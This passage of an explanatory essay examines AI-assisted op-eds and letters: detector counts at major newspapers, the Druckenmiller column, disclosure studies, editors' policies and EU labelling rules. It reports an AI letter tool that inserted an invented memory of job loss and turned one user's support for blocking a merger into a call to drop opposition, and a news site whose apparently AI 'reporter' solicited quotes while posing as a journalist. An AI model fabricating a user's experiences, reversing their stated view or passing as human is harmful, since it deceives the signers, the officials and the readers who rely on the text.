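The team also collected 45,000 opinion pieces that *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* published between August 2022 and September 2025. The flagged share rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.56% of the three papers' opinion pieces and 0.71% of their news articles, so opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely to be flagged. The gap was widest at the *Post* (5.51% against 0.55%) and narrowest at the *Times* (2.94% against 1.80%).

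Most of the flagged authors were occasional contributors. Politicians, executives and scientists were flagged at the highest rates, while the rate for veteran columnists stayed below 0.5%. Most flagged pieces mixed human and AI text. The summer figures cover 3,420 opinion pieces, so Pangram flagged about 156, about 21 of them as fully AI-generated.

Hardly any of the flagged newspaper articles disclosed AI use. Russell and colleagues found five disclosures in the 100 they read, and the preprint reports seven in a check of 200. Those 200 articles came from the general newspaper sample, so they do not give a disclosure rate for op-eds, but the preprint also describes AI use in op-eds as almost completely undisclosed. Of the 200 newspapers involved, 186 had no public policy on AI, which means many of the writers broke no published rule.

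Someone still has to take responsibility for what the software adds. Russell and colleagues checked 100 news articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and five of the human-labelled ones.

Two newsrooms also used Pangram for smaller counts in 2026. Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, reported Semafor's analysis of 310 guest pieces that the same three national papers had run over the previous month. Pangram labelled ten as AI, meaning it attributed more than 80% of the text to a machine, and another 40 as partly AI. At least twelve of the 50 appeared in the *Times*, which bans the use of AI in drafting guest essays.

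Politicians' op-eds were flagged at the highest rate. *New York politicians are using AI to write their op-eds* (New York Focus, 2026) tested 54 op-eds that New York elected officials had published since 1 May in *City & State*, the Albany *Times Union* and the New York *Daily News*. The AI detector Pangram flagged 28 of them, and none of those 28 disclosed any AI use.

| Count | Texts | Period | Number | Partly or fully AI, according to Pangram |
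|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | All opinion pieces at three national papers | June–September 2025 | 3,420 | 4.6% |
| Albergotti | Guest pieces at the same papers | July–August 2026 | 310 | 16% |
| New York Focus | Op-eds by New York elected officials | From May 2026 | 54 | 52% |

The counts can't be compared directly over time. The 2025 figure includes staff columnists, who rarely use AI, so a count of guests alone would have been higher that year. Elected officials had ghostwriters long before chatbots, as many officials in the New York sample pointed out, so some of the 52% is probably staff using a new tool for work they already did.

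### What a flag can show

Pangram seems reliable enough for counting, though some of the researchers behind the audit are affiliated with Pangram Labs, which makes it. As a check, Russell and colleagues ran it on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when few people could have had a chatbot write for them. Pangram flagged five, a false-positive rate (the share of human-written texts wrongly flagged) of 0.1%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag three or four of the 3,420 pieces from summer 2025, far fewer than the 156 it flagged. A few mistaken flags barely affect the total, but each one could lead to a false accusation against a writer.

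A flag is also weak evidence of how the signer used AI. Pangram rated an essay in the *Post* by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth, as 100% AI-written. Schnell told Albergotti that he had written it from his own thinking, then used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. He also pointed to evidence that detectors are biased against non-native speakers like himself. If his account is accurate, he used AI mostly for polishing, but someone who typed a one-line request and pasted in the answer could get the same score, because a detector examines only the wording.

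New York Focus asked the signers whether and how they had used AI. Nine politicians acknowledged that they or a co-author had used it, in a total of ten articles. Four denied it, five could not be sure and nine did not reply. None admitted to having AI write a whole piece. Frank Morano, a city councillor who had written about legalising cats in corner shops, said he used ChatGPT to "organize and refine" his ideas. An assemblyman's office used AI to cut more than 800 words after the *Daily News* asked for a shorter piece. The team of Adrienne Adams, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, had AI compile and summarise her public remarks and internal interviews about child care, which is closer to drafting from notes than to editing. People who have just been caught using AI have a reason to play it down, so these accounts probably understate how much they used it.

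The five who could not be sure said that too many people had worked on the text. Even an honest signer can't accurately disclose which tools were used in such a case without asking everyone involved. Editors also had trouble recognizing AI help. Akum Norder, who edits opinion pieces at the *Times Union*, had not suspected it in the Albany mayor's op-ed because the first draft contained punctuation errors and resembled four earlier pieces by the mayor.

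### The Druckenmiller column

On 24 August 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* published "Let the Bond Market Speak", in which the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller attacked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for intervening to hold down government bond yields. Druckenmiller had worked with Bessent under George Soros, and the press sometimes calls him Bessent's mentor, so the column drew wide attention. Within a day, readers were posting results from the AI detector Pangram that rated it 100% AI.

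Druckenmiller confirmed it to the Washington news outlet NOTUS on the Tuesday. "Of course I used AI," he said in *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI* (Stein, 2026), adding that he now writes everything that way, for the same reason he uses a calculator. *Druckenmiller says he used AI to write WSJ op-ed criticizing Bessent* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), which carries its own notice of AI drafting, includes more of the interview. "My name is on the piece," Druckenmiller said. "It's my message." He denied that AI had written the entire column and said he had rejected many of its suggestions.

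Nover (2026) reported in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* that the *Journal* told readers nothing about AI when it published the column and added no note after the admission. Its editorial page editor, Paul Gigot, said that nobody could doubt the op-ed was Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. But some newsroom staff and the paper's union were worried about the precedent, according to LoGiurato (2026) in *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon*.

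The *Financial Times* had reacted very differently earlier that month, when readers questioned a column by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann. In a note at the top of the column, quoted by Axios, the paper told readers that AI had condensed a longer draft before Hausmann submitted it and that its code prohibits AI in the writing process. Condensing a finished draft is a fairly mild form of AI co-authorship. Druckenmiller's use was probably heavier, but readers of his column were told nothing about it.

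Most of what readers would infer from Druckenmiller's signature seems to have been true. He knows bond markets, evidently holds the view, and stood by the column when challenged. A note about AI would mainly have corrected any impression that he wrote the sentences himself. Readers still would not have known whether he owned Treasury bonds or had bet against them, an obvious question to ask an investor who writes about bond yields.

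### A letter that reversed its signer's view

Letters to officials are easier to organise than op-eds because no editor screens them. In August 2026 a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted Californians, asking them to write to their attorney general, Rob Bonta. Bonta was leading several states in a lawsuit to stop Paramount Skydance from taking over Warner Bros. Discovery. In the texts, the group warned that California could lose thousands of jobs because of the case, since Paramount's chief executive had reportedly threatened to move the studio out of the state.

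Rachel Antell, an archival producer for documentaries, tried the group's letter-writing page and described the result in *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’* (2026). The group invited her to describe a time when she or someone close to her had lost a job or struggled to make ends meet. She instead typed one sentence thanking Bonta for working to block the merger. Moments later, a draft arrived in her email, ready to send, with her name, email address and postcode at the bottom. It included a memory of struggling to find steady work, which she had never mentioned, and a call for Bonta to "drop your opposition" to the merger.

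The account and screenshots are Antell's own. She is not neutral, since she had signed an open letter against the merger. She tried the tool once, with a message the page's designers presumably hadn't expected, so her experience can't show how often it changed what people meant. Most likely, the operator had fixed the letter's conclusion in advance and the software used whatever people typed as material for a personal story. Supporters of the merger would not have seen their position reversed, but their letters might also have contained invented memories.

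The software came from Influent, a company founded by Tanner Kelly, who also co-founded the group. Antell, citing *Variety*, writes that Kelly calls the letters "AI-assisted" and says the tool helps people tell their real stories. She acknowledges that senders could review a draft before it went out.

Who paid for the campaign is less clear. In The Intercept's *This Mysterious “Astroturf” Group Popped Up to Defend the Paramount Merger* (2026), Kelly refused to name the group's donors but said it operated independently of Paramount. He denied that it was "astroturf", meaning fake grassroots support, and pointed to the "hundreds of real people" taking part. Warner Bros. Discovery denied paying for the text messages, and Paramount did not respond. The merger dispute ended in a settlement in September, as Common Dreams' *‘Massive Betrayal’: Fury at Newsom and Bonta Over Merger Deal With Paramount*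 (2026) reported. It is unknown whether the letters influenced the settlement.

Federal regulators had faced a cruder version of the problem in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. Nearly 18 million of the about 22 million public comments were fake, according to a report by New York's attorney general that Antell cites. The broadband industry was behind some of them. Many of the fake comments carried the names of people who had not written them, a fraud officials can expose by contacting the supposed signers. That check works less well against a tool like Influent's, because its signers are real, they sent the letters themselves, and many would say they agree with what they sent. Officials would have to ask whether the story in the letter was the signer's own.

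Officials may not read the letters closely. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that members of Congress and their staff use AI to sort constituent mail and to write speeches and press releases. If an office uses software to count letters for and against, an invented hardship in a letter probably does less harm than a reversal of the writer's position.

### A news site with an AI reporter

In April 2026, a reporter named Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy advocacy group Encode. Chen wanted comments, in writing only, for a story about an AI bill in Tennessee. He said he worked for *The Wire by Acutus*, a news site that had launched in December 2025 and published 94 articles with no bylines or named editors.

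Calvin passed the email to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies and is sharply critical of OpenAI. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston concluded that Chen was almost certainly a program. Pangram rated 69% of the site's articles as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. Johnston's stronger evidence is the site's publicly viewable code, which contained a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a box for questions for an "AI interviewer" to ask. The site also exposed its editing records. In a typical article, 44 seconds passed between the first and last corrections, and someone published it about ten seconds later. The site's automated reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, but the site published all of them.

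Chen had also emailed other people. The campaign group PauseAI says in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* that Chen wrote to it in February about what he called "escalating anti-AI radicalism". Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, wrote on LinkedIn that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with the site, which he took to be the work of independent journalists. Quoting real experts could give the site authority even though it had no signer.

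The evidence about who ran Acutus is less direct, but it makes a link to the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs plausible. Only four posts on X had linked to the site, and the firm's president, Patrick Hynes, had written or shared two of them. Acutus articles often favoured industries and causes that Novus represents, and one quoted Hynes without mentioning any connection between his firm and the site.

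Johnston's claim about OpenAI depends on several more links. Novus lists as a client the consulting firm Targeted Victory, whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a $125 million political fund financed mainly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm a16z. These ties don't show that the fund paid for Acutus, and Futurism called the evidence "not a smoking gun". According to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026), OpenAI and Leading the Future later distanced themselves from the site, which had published nothing new since the exposure. The site had attracted almost no readers.

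### Differences from medical ghostwriting

Persuasive texts now cost far less to produce. DesignWrite charged Wyeth at least $20,000 for a review, and the work took months before the signer saw a draft. A chatbot can draft an op-ed in under a minute for a few cents at most. Human checking can also be quick. At Acutus's typical pace, the recorded corrections for all 94 articles would have taken about an hour and a half, excluding any time people spent reading before their first correction. When texts were expensive, companies ordered them where a famous name and a respected journal would justify the expense. A campaign can now afford a separate letter for every person on its mailing list, even though most of them are unknown to the public.

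One source can also write for many signers. Wyeth's staff tried to reuse commissioned drafts under new names, but someone had to rework each one so the copies wouldn't match. An AI letter tool varies the wording automatically, which removes the identical text that has long let officials recognise and discount form letters.

Often, however, AI-assisted opinion writing has no sponsor. Wyeth decided what its articles should say before it found anyone to sign them, whereas Druckenmiller, Schnell and Morano say they started with their own views and then turned to AI for help. Nothing suggests that an AI company wanted their columns to reach a particular conclusion. Readers may overestimate such a signer's effort or knowledge, but AI help alone does not create a false appearance of independence.

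Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the New York State Senate's technology committee, published an op-ed calling for regulation of data centres. Pangram flagged one paragraph of it. When New York Focus asked about the paragraph, Gonzalez's spokesperson said that the office had not used AI, but that one of several outside "stakeholders" who contributed to the article had. The spokesperson declined to name that person. A label reading "written with AI assistance" would have been accurate, but readers would still not have known that outsiders had helped write a senator's argument for regulating an industry.

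## The case for telling readers that an AI system helped

A written argument normally shows that someone thought about it. In *I'm Begging You*, a *New York Times* column, Stephens (2026) observes that people forgive a word spoken in anger more easily than one written in anger, because "the fact that it was written tells us that it was considered". People ask for promises in writing partly for the same reason. When a chatbot supplies the words, the argument still looks considered, but readers can't tell whether the person who signed it did any thinking.

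Stephens calls writing with AI unethical when people pass off its words, ideas and information as their own, and he thinks an acknowledgement largely solves that problem. His main complaint is that people who let AI write for them get worse at thinking, which a label would not prevent. The newsletter writer brokenbottleboy is harsher, arguing in *AI;DR* that AI output "tells you nothing about how someone else thinks and feels". That may be fair for a letter made from a one-line request, but readers can still learn a good deal about the signer from a draft that AI polished. After Stanley Druckenmiller admitted using AI for his column on the bond market, the investor Jason Calacanis wrote that such a piece needed a clear disclosure "in the first sentence", according to Jewish World Review.

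Disclosure would help readers judge a writer's expertise, whatever they think of AI prose. Suppose that equal numbers of specialists and laymen write to a newspaper about indoor air. Without help, 60% of the specialists and 10% of the laymen produce a well-argued letter, so the odds are 6 to 1 that such a letter comes from a specialist. With a chatbot, 90% of both groups produce one, so a good letter is no evidence either way. If half of each group uses a chatbot and nobody mentions it, 75% of the specialists and 50% of the laymen produce good letters, and the odds fall to 1.5 to 1. Readers who assume that every letter is unaided, as Zhu and Molnar's participants seemed to do with emails, would still give odds of 6 to 1, four times too high. If everyone disclosed, readers could correctly give 6 to 1 for good unlabelled letters and ignore the quality of the labelled ones. Specialists who write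 unaided would gain most, because without disclosure readers can't tell their letters from the aided ones.

Druckenmiller compared AI to a calculator, which nobody expects a writer to declare. Columbia Journalism Review's *Slippery Slop* (2026) answers that a calculator performs a discrete task but cannot build a complex financial model or decide which assumptions to make. Readers of a column on bond yields rely on an investor's judgement for both. The judgement may well have been Druckenmiller's own, but readers had no way of knowing.

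### Which parts of the medical argument carry over

The closest medical parallel is the guest author. An academic who signed one of Wyeth's reviews after a quick read and a nurse who signs a chatbot's letter both lend their reputations to reasoning they did not do. Both may be unable to tell a reader why the text cites one study and leaves out another. The ICMJE requires authors to be accountable for the whole article partly because of this concern.

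Concerns about how evidence is chosen in medical ghostwriting apply only partly to AI help. Wyeth's planners decided which uncertainties to stress because they had drugs to sell, and there is no comparable reason for most chatbots to favour one side of a gas ban. But if a hundred people ask the same chatbot for the case against the ban, many of them may get the same three studies. A councillor who assumes that each of them searched the research separately will overrate the evidence. A note in the letters saying that AI helped would give the councillor some reason to suspect the overlap.

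The argument about hidden sponsors mostly doesn't carry over to AI help. Naming DesignWrite would have helped doctors because it would have led them to Wyeth, but naming ChatGPT leads readers to OpenAI, which has no obvious interest in whether a town allows gas boilers. An op-ed about regulating AI companies might be an exception.

The argument that ghostwriting is unfair to the hidden writer does not carry over to AI. People credit human collaborators partly because they deserve it, and a medical writer left off the byline loses a publication, but a chatbot has no career to harm. Writers seem to recognize this difference. Fang and colleagues cite research by Draxler and others in which people were less likely to acknowledge an AI system's contribution than a human's. A rule on AI help would therefore have to work without one of the usual reasons for giving credit.

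Supporters of disclosure also have to say how they would treat human ghostwriters, whom op-ed pages have long tolerated. The media blogger Dan Kennedy has been consistent, criticising candidates' ghostwritten op-eds in 2009 and asking in *AI commentaries are an abomination* (Kennedy, 2026) for "full transparency about who's actually doing the writing". His rule would apply whether a press office or a chatbot wrote a senator's op-ed.

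### When readers and writers think disclosure is necessary

Fang and colleagues cite a survey of more than 6,000 people by Trusting News, a project on public trust in journalism, in which 93.8% wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI. Such figures show that people generally want disclosure, but not which kinds of help they have in mind. Fang and colleagues designed their study of vignettes, or imaginary writing situations, to find out.

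They recruited 823 adults in the United States through the research platform Prolific in August 2025 and kept 727 after removing incomplete, duplicate or suspicious responses and people who failed attention checks. Each participant read one vignette, either as the reader of a text or as its writer, and answered yes or no to whether disclosing the AI help was necessary. The text belonged to one of six scenarios, such as a job application or a tutorial. The vignette then described the help in four respects, each set high or low:

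- replaceability, or whether the writer could have produced something comparable without AI
- effortfulness, or how much work the writer put in
- intentionality, or how far the writer steered the AI towards a definite goal
- directness, or how much of the AI's output went into the final text with little change

The researchers used eight of the 16 possible combinations, making 96 versions with about eight participants each. That is too few to judge any single situation, but enough to estimate each factor's average effect.

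When the person in the vignette let the AI lead, writers had 79.7% lower odds than readers of calling disclosure necessary. If 80% of readers called it necessary in such a vignette, about 45% of comparable writers would. When the person steered the AI closely, readers' odds of calling disclosure necessary fell by about 71% and writers' odds rose by about 36%. The study's coefficients imply that writers' odds were then only about 4% or 5% lower than readers'.

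Fang and her co-authors suggest that people either take too much credit for good results or have come to see AI as an ordinary part of their software. The researchers expect the true gap to be wider, since participants imagining themselves as writers may have said yes to appear honest. However, the participants only imagined these situations and never had to label their own work.

Participants in the study were concerned about work the writer could not have done alone. This supports the argument from signatures, since that is when a fluent text would most mislead readers about the signer's knowledge. But participants were indifferent to effort, which fits less well with Stephens and Calacanis, who both complain about people who can't be bothered to write. The case for disclosure is probably stronger if it rests on knowledge and judgement than on effort.

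### What opinion editors require

After *The Wall Street Journal* defended the Druckenmiller column, Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, contacted opinion editors at 24 prominent American newspapers. In *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports that none of those who replied would follow the *Journal*. Editors with looser rules may have been less eager to reply.

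The editors disagreed about what contributors may use AI for. The *New York Times* row below is based on Harrison Dupré's *New York Times Issues Stern Warning to Its Freelance Writers About AI*, which describes a reminder the paper sent in May 2026. The *Journal* row is based on Paul Gigot's statement, as quoted by Kennedy.

| Newspaper | AI help it accepts from outside writers | AI help it rejects |
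|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | "High-level" brainstorming | Drafting, editing, improving or rephrasing |
| *Los Angeles Times* | Research and reporting | Generated text |
| *USA Today* | Basic spelling and grammar checks | Anything more |
| *The Oregonian* (its editor's view) | Polishing, since a ban would be hard to justify | Generating the argument or the draft |
| *The Wall Street Journal* | Research, grammar, editing "and more" | No stated ban, but the argument must be the author's own |

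The *Los Angeles Times* would apparently accept a piece by Joan Petrie, the retired nurse who wrote against a ban on gas connections, if she had a chatbot find and summarise the studies and then wrote every sentence herself. Readers would wrongly infer that she knew the research. *The New York Times* would turn her down if she knew the research thoroughly but had a chatbot smooth her sentences, even though readers would be mistaken about little except her prose. Rules about generated text are easier to state than rules about knowledge, but they protect readers less directly.

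Most of these policies restrict AI use rather than require writers to disclose it. A strict ban can still inform readers if writers obey it, because a byline in a paper that forbids AI text implies that a person wrote the piece. Megan Schrader of *The Denver Post* screens submissions with Grammarly's detector but is certain that the paper has published AI-written material without knowing it. Chris Jones, the *Chicago Tribune*'s editorial page editor, told Benton that he wants opinions "crafted and honed by humans", but editors cannot check that from the finished text.

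A dispute in November 2026 shows the difficulty of enforcing rules on AI use. *The New York Times* ran an essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert against cutting off relatives over politics, and the detector Pangram attributed more than 70% of it to AI. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, reports that Alpert says he knew the newspaper's rules and denies using AI beyond accepting occasional spelling and grammar suggestions. Pangram also attributed over 90% of the text of several of his other 2026 articles to AI, but classed his pieces from the 2010s as human. Alpert says that his style has changed and that such accusations are hard to defend against. When a writer and a detector disagree, a newspaper has to decide which to believe, whether it bans AI or requires disclosure.

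Abu-Fadel's article carries a notice that AI drafted it and editors then revised it carefully. It also quotes a person called Fleischer without saying who that is. Human reporters make such slips too, but a reader who has seen the notice knows to check the details against Benton's original.

### Graded rules and the line between polishing and drafting

Russell and colleagues, who found that newspapers seldom disclose AI use, propose that editors publish rules with three levels. Writers could use AI for grammar and style without disclosing it, if the newspaper allowed that. They would have to disclose using it for summaries and deeper rewrites, and they could not use it to generate a full article. Reporters would keep notes or logs of their AI use so they could describe it accurately later. Outside contributors would submit a statement about AI use with their articles, and editors might check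 submissions for signs of AI.

The statement is probably the most useful part for op-eds. A signer who is never asked about AI help can stay silent without lying, but a false written answer gives the editor a clear reason to refuse future work. Requiring a statement would also make busy signers find out how their op-eds were written. With a form due before publication, the New York officials who were unsure about their own op-eds would have had to ask their staff.

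Critics can reply that polishing turns into drafting by small steps, so any boundary is arbitrary. A system that fixes a clumsy sentence may also improve the transition that follows, then suggest a better example. In *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, a paper about AI in ethics research, Loi (2026) argues that phrases such as "substantial AI assistance" have no precise boundaries, and that even honest authors will resolve the doubt in their own favour. They may forget how much AI shaped an early outline because they wrote the last draft themselves. They may compare themselves with someone who pasted in an answer unread rather than with someone who used no AI. They may also write that they "consulted" AI tools, which is true of almost any amount of help.

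Correcting "recieve" clearly differs from asking for three reasons to oppose a gas ban, even if the boundary between such cases is vague. For harder cases, one option is to ask writers to describe the help they got instead of categorizing it, so that readers can decide how much it matters. Fang and her co-authors do this in their own paper. They report high replaceability, effort and intentionality and low directness, and explain that they used Grammarly to check grammar and occasionally ChatGPT to make sentences more fluent.

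Loi goes further by asking authors to document the whole process. Models drafted passages of his paper under his direction, and he has archived a record of how it was made. Such a record may suit philosophers who disagree about what counts as doing ethics, but few people would open an archive to check a 700-word op-ed. Alpert asked whether writers must now spend extra time documenting their work in case someone accuses them.

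An opinion page could use a shorter test based on content and ask the signer whether any claim, source or reason in the piece first came from an AI system. If Petrie wrote the argument and the system only rearranged her sentences, she could answer no. If the system added a study, she would have to say so, however many hours she spent revising. Some cases would still be unclear. If the system changed "seems thin to me" to "does not exist", it arguably made a new claim, and Petrie would answer correctly only if she compared the two versions. But the doubt would then be about a particular sentence, which she and an editor could discuss.

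### Labelling laws

The European Union's AI Act places separate duties on providers, the companies that build AI systems, and deployers, the people or organisations that use them. Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output in a form that other software can detect. This duty does not apply to tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input, so legislators too had to separate polishing from drafting. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic explained in August 2026 how it would mark text from its Claude models.

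The EU AI Act requires deployers to label AI-generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* lists politics, public health, justice, consumer safety and financial developments among the subjects that the European Commission's guidelines cover, which would include most op-eds. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, written about the draft guidelines, describes the duty as also covering AI-edited text.

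The exception for publishers is broad in principle. The Act, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, requires no label if the text has undergone "a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation "holds editorial responsibility" for publishing it. The Commission reads the first condition strictly in its guidelines. Stephenson Harwood reports that a cursory check is not enough, and that any material change by AI after an editor signs off cancels the exception. The guidelines do not bind courts, and William Fry's *Part 1* notes that the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over interpretation, though national authorities will probably follow the Commission closely.

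A voluntary code of practice sets out practical ways to comply. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June. Once the Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, approve the code as adequate, companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. In a statement carried by ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *European Commission published the final Code of Practice on marking and labelling* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said Europeans "have a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they read, especially when it can shape public debate.

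Article 50 applied from 2 August 2026, but BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* reported on 2 December that the marking duties were taking effect that day. The December date was most likely the end of a grace period for systems already on the market.

China's rules, in force since September 2025, rely more on platforms. AI services must add visible notices to generated text in many cases and put hidden labels in the file's metadata. People who post such text must declare it. Platforms check for the hidden label and, if they find it, tell readers that the post is AI-generated. Without the label, they say that the post may be AI-generated if the user has declared it, or that it is suspected to be if they detect other traces of AI. The rules have no general exception for text that an editor has reviewed.

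American state laws mostly don't regulate AI help in writing that a person signs. California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to mark AI-generated images, video and audio, but not text. An earlier California law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. That law applies to automated accounts, so it doesn't cover a person who signs and sends a letter written by a chatbot.

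### An AI-drafted op-ed under Article 50

Suppose Petrie lives in Cork, Ireland, a chatbot drafts her op-ed against the gas ban, and a local newspaper publishes it in December 2026 after an editor checks it. The chatbot's provider has to mark the draft, whatever the editor does later. But the mark is meant for software, so the newspaper's readers won't see it.

Petrie probably has no duty to label anything. The Act does not treat people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and a retired nurse writing about local politics seems to fit that description. If she wrote the piece as paid work for the gas company, the company might be the deployer. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* mentions contractors and freelancers who operate a system on an organisation's behalf and under its control.

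The newspaper's position is less certain, since it published AI text without using an AI system itself. If it counts as a deployer, the result depends on what the editor did. An editor who opened the three studies, corrected a figure and had the authority to reject the piece has probably reviewed it substantively, in which case the newspaper needs no label as long as it takes editorial responsibility. If the editor only fixed the spelling, the exception would probably fail. It would also fail if the newspaper's software rewrote the article to fit the page after the editor approved it, unless someone reviewed the new version.

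Cork readers will therefore most likely see no label. They can expect the newspaper to answer for mistakes, as they would infer from a signed article. They will still assume that Petrie knows the research. Article 50 does not require anyone to mention the gas company's fee.

A site like *The Wire by Acutus*, with its hurried corrections and no named editors, would find it harder to use the exception. The letters that Influent's software wrote to California's attorney general would probably not need a label even in Europe, because the senders were writing to an official, not publishing to inform the public.

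## The case against a duty to name the tool

Opponents of tool disclosure hold two different views. Some think readers need to know whether the signer believes the argument, has the standing to make it and has a stake in it, and that the choice of software doesn't matter. They can still support strict rules about money. Others think some writers owe readers no disclosure at all, whether about software, money or their own names.

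### Paul Gigot's argument

When Paul Gigot of *The Wall Street Journal* first defended Stanley Druckenmiller's AI-assisted column, he asked only whether the argument was the author's own and whether the author had the standing and credibility to make it. He soon gave his reasons in a column. In the extracts carried by Talking Biz News, he points out that many contributors, especially politicians and chief executives, employ speechwriters or hire a "Beltway writing shop", a Washington firm that drafts articles for clients. "How different is that from using AI to streamline an essay?" he asks. He suspects that Druckenmiller's staff helped with earlier pieces, but he thinks the ideas were Druckenmiller's each time, whether the help came from staff or AI.

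Gigot also doubts that a disclosure rule could work. According to a summary in the Greek newspaper To Vima, he asks whether papers would have to question every contributor about exactly how they used a chatbot. In *On The Wall Street Journal's A.I.-Written Op-ed*, Spiers quotes his remark that Druckenmiller's "sin against the media pharisees was admitting its use". Gigot has a point, because if editors can't check the answers, a disclosure rule mostly catches people who answer honestly.

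Gigot's defence works best for someone as well known as Druckenmiller. Readers could compare the column with decades of his public statements, and Gigot had dealt with him for years. Spiers, who teaches opinion writing and contributes to *The New York Times*, says the column repeated what Wall Street already believed and was interesting only because a former mentor of the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had signed it. She means this as criticism, but it partly supports Gigot, because if readers wanted Druckenmiller's judgement of Bessent, they lost little when software arranged the sentences.

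An unknown contributor such as Joan Petrie, the retired nurse who opposes a ban on gas connections, has no history with the editor, and most readers can judge her grasp of the research only from her letter. If a chatbot wrote it, the letter is no longer evidence that she has the standing Gigot asks for. The tool is irrelevant to standing only when the evidence of standing comes from outside the text. An editor could get such evidence by phoning her and asking what the three studies measured.

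Gigot's test therefore favours people who are already famous. Dhawan (2026), in *AI writing is A-ok if you’re a billionaire*, contrasts Druckenmiller's treatment with that of two novelists who lost book deals after accusations of AI use. That comparison is a little unfair, since people buy novels for the writing. A closer match is Santiago Schnell, the Dartmouth provost whose op-ed a detector also rated as entirely AI. Requarth (2026), in *Feels like thinking*, notes that Schnell gave much the same defence as Druckenmiller, that he developed the ideas, weighed the evidence and decided what went into the final text. Schnell resigned after a Dartmouth investigation, having also faced allegations about his scholarly work. Universities have their own rules, so the different outcomes don't prove a double standard. Dhawan would have every article, whoever wrote it, list its sources and what AI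 contributed.

### The comparison with hired writers

If a chatbot is no different from a speechwriter, readers could be told about both or about neither. Richard Tofel and Dan Kennedy, who write about journalism, both accept that human and machine help call for similar rules, but they disagree about op-eds.

Tofel (2026), in *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing*, generally favours disclosure but makes an exception for op-eds. He would allow AI to compose journalism under a byline such as "By Susie Smith and Claude", and he wants ghostwritten books and articles labelled too, because the reader deserves to know about either kind of help. He would also require a label for substantive editing, though not for copy editing or cutting for length. In a passage Kennedy quotes, he says disclosure matters less when a president or chief executive signs an op-ed, even if AI wrote it, because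 readers "likely understand roughly how this works". He says editors must still find out who or what wrote the piece and make sure that the signer stands behind every word. Tofel thinks the *Journal* was "mostly right".

His exception depends on what readers assume. They probably suspect that a president has help, but they have less reason to suspect that a nurse or a shopkeeper does. Zhu and Molnar's experiment with emails also suggests that people who know about a practice in general may not think of it when they read a particular text.

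Tofel also asks more of editors than Gigot does. He would have the *Journal* ask Druckenmiller about his methods before publication, even if it told readers nothing. This would partly address the objection that signers can't answer for a text they didn't draft, though readers would have to trust that the editor had asked.

Kennedy, by contrast, would require disclosure whenever a ghostwriter or an AI system wrote a chief executive's op-ed. He thinks disclosure is fair to readers and that an argument should count for less if executives "can't bother to write it themselves". The second reason is less persuasive. A good case against a tax is just as good if an assistant wrote it, although readers learn less about how much the executive cares.

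He still tolerates uncredited speechwriting, since a speaker has to deliver the words, but he is puzzled by Joe Biden's campaign for the 1988 presidential nomination. No one objected to Biden's speechwriters, yet he had to leave the race after borrowing passages from Neil Kinnock, the leader of Britain's Labour Party. One difference is that speechwriters agree to the arrangement. Another is that Kinnock was describing his own family of miners, and Biden repeated the lines as though they described his. If the second difference explains the reaction, people will accept hired words as long as the words don't mislead them about the speaker. An AI-drafted letter that invents a memory of unemployment for its signer would fail that test, whereas Druckenmiller's column probably passes it.

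Spiers rejects the comparison with human help altogether. She says an editor helps a writer sharpen an argument, but a writer who turns to AI gives up "the architecture of an argument and the actual human thinking behind it". That is true of some AI use, but also of some ghostwriting. In the arrangement Kennedy describes, the ghostwriter talks to the client, writes the piece and gets it approved, and could do most of the reasoning. The practical difference may be that a ghostwriter usually needs the client to say something first, while a chatbot will produce 700 confident words from a topic alone.

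### What the hidden sponsor explains

Supporters of Gigot's position can also draw on the medical cases. They can argue that Wyeth's reviews misled doctors mainly because a company that sold hormones had chosen the messages, and much less because DesignWrite's staff wrote the text. If a professor paid a writer out of her own pocket to set down her own opinion of hormone therapy, doctors who read the article would overrate her writing and perhaps her diligence. If Wyeth instead chose the conclusion and paid her to write every word herself, the article would have no ghostwriter but would mislead doctors far more.

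This reading is largely right, but it doesn't account for all the evidence. Wyeth's supplement on breast health named the company as its funder and still misled physicians about who had decided its messages. Interest disclosure therefore has to cover who decided what a text would say as well as who paid for it. Gigot's supporters can accept this without giving up any part of their argument.

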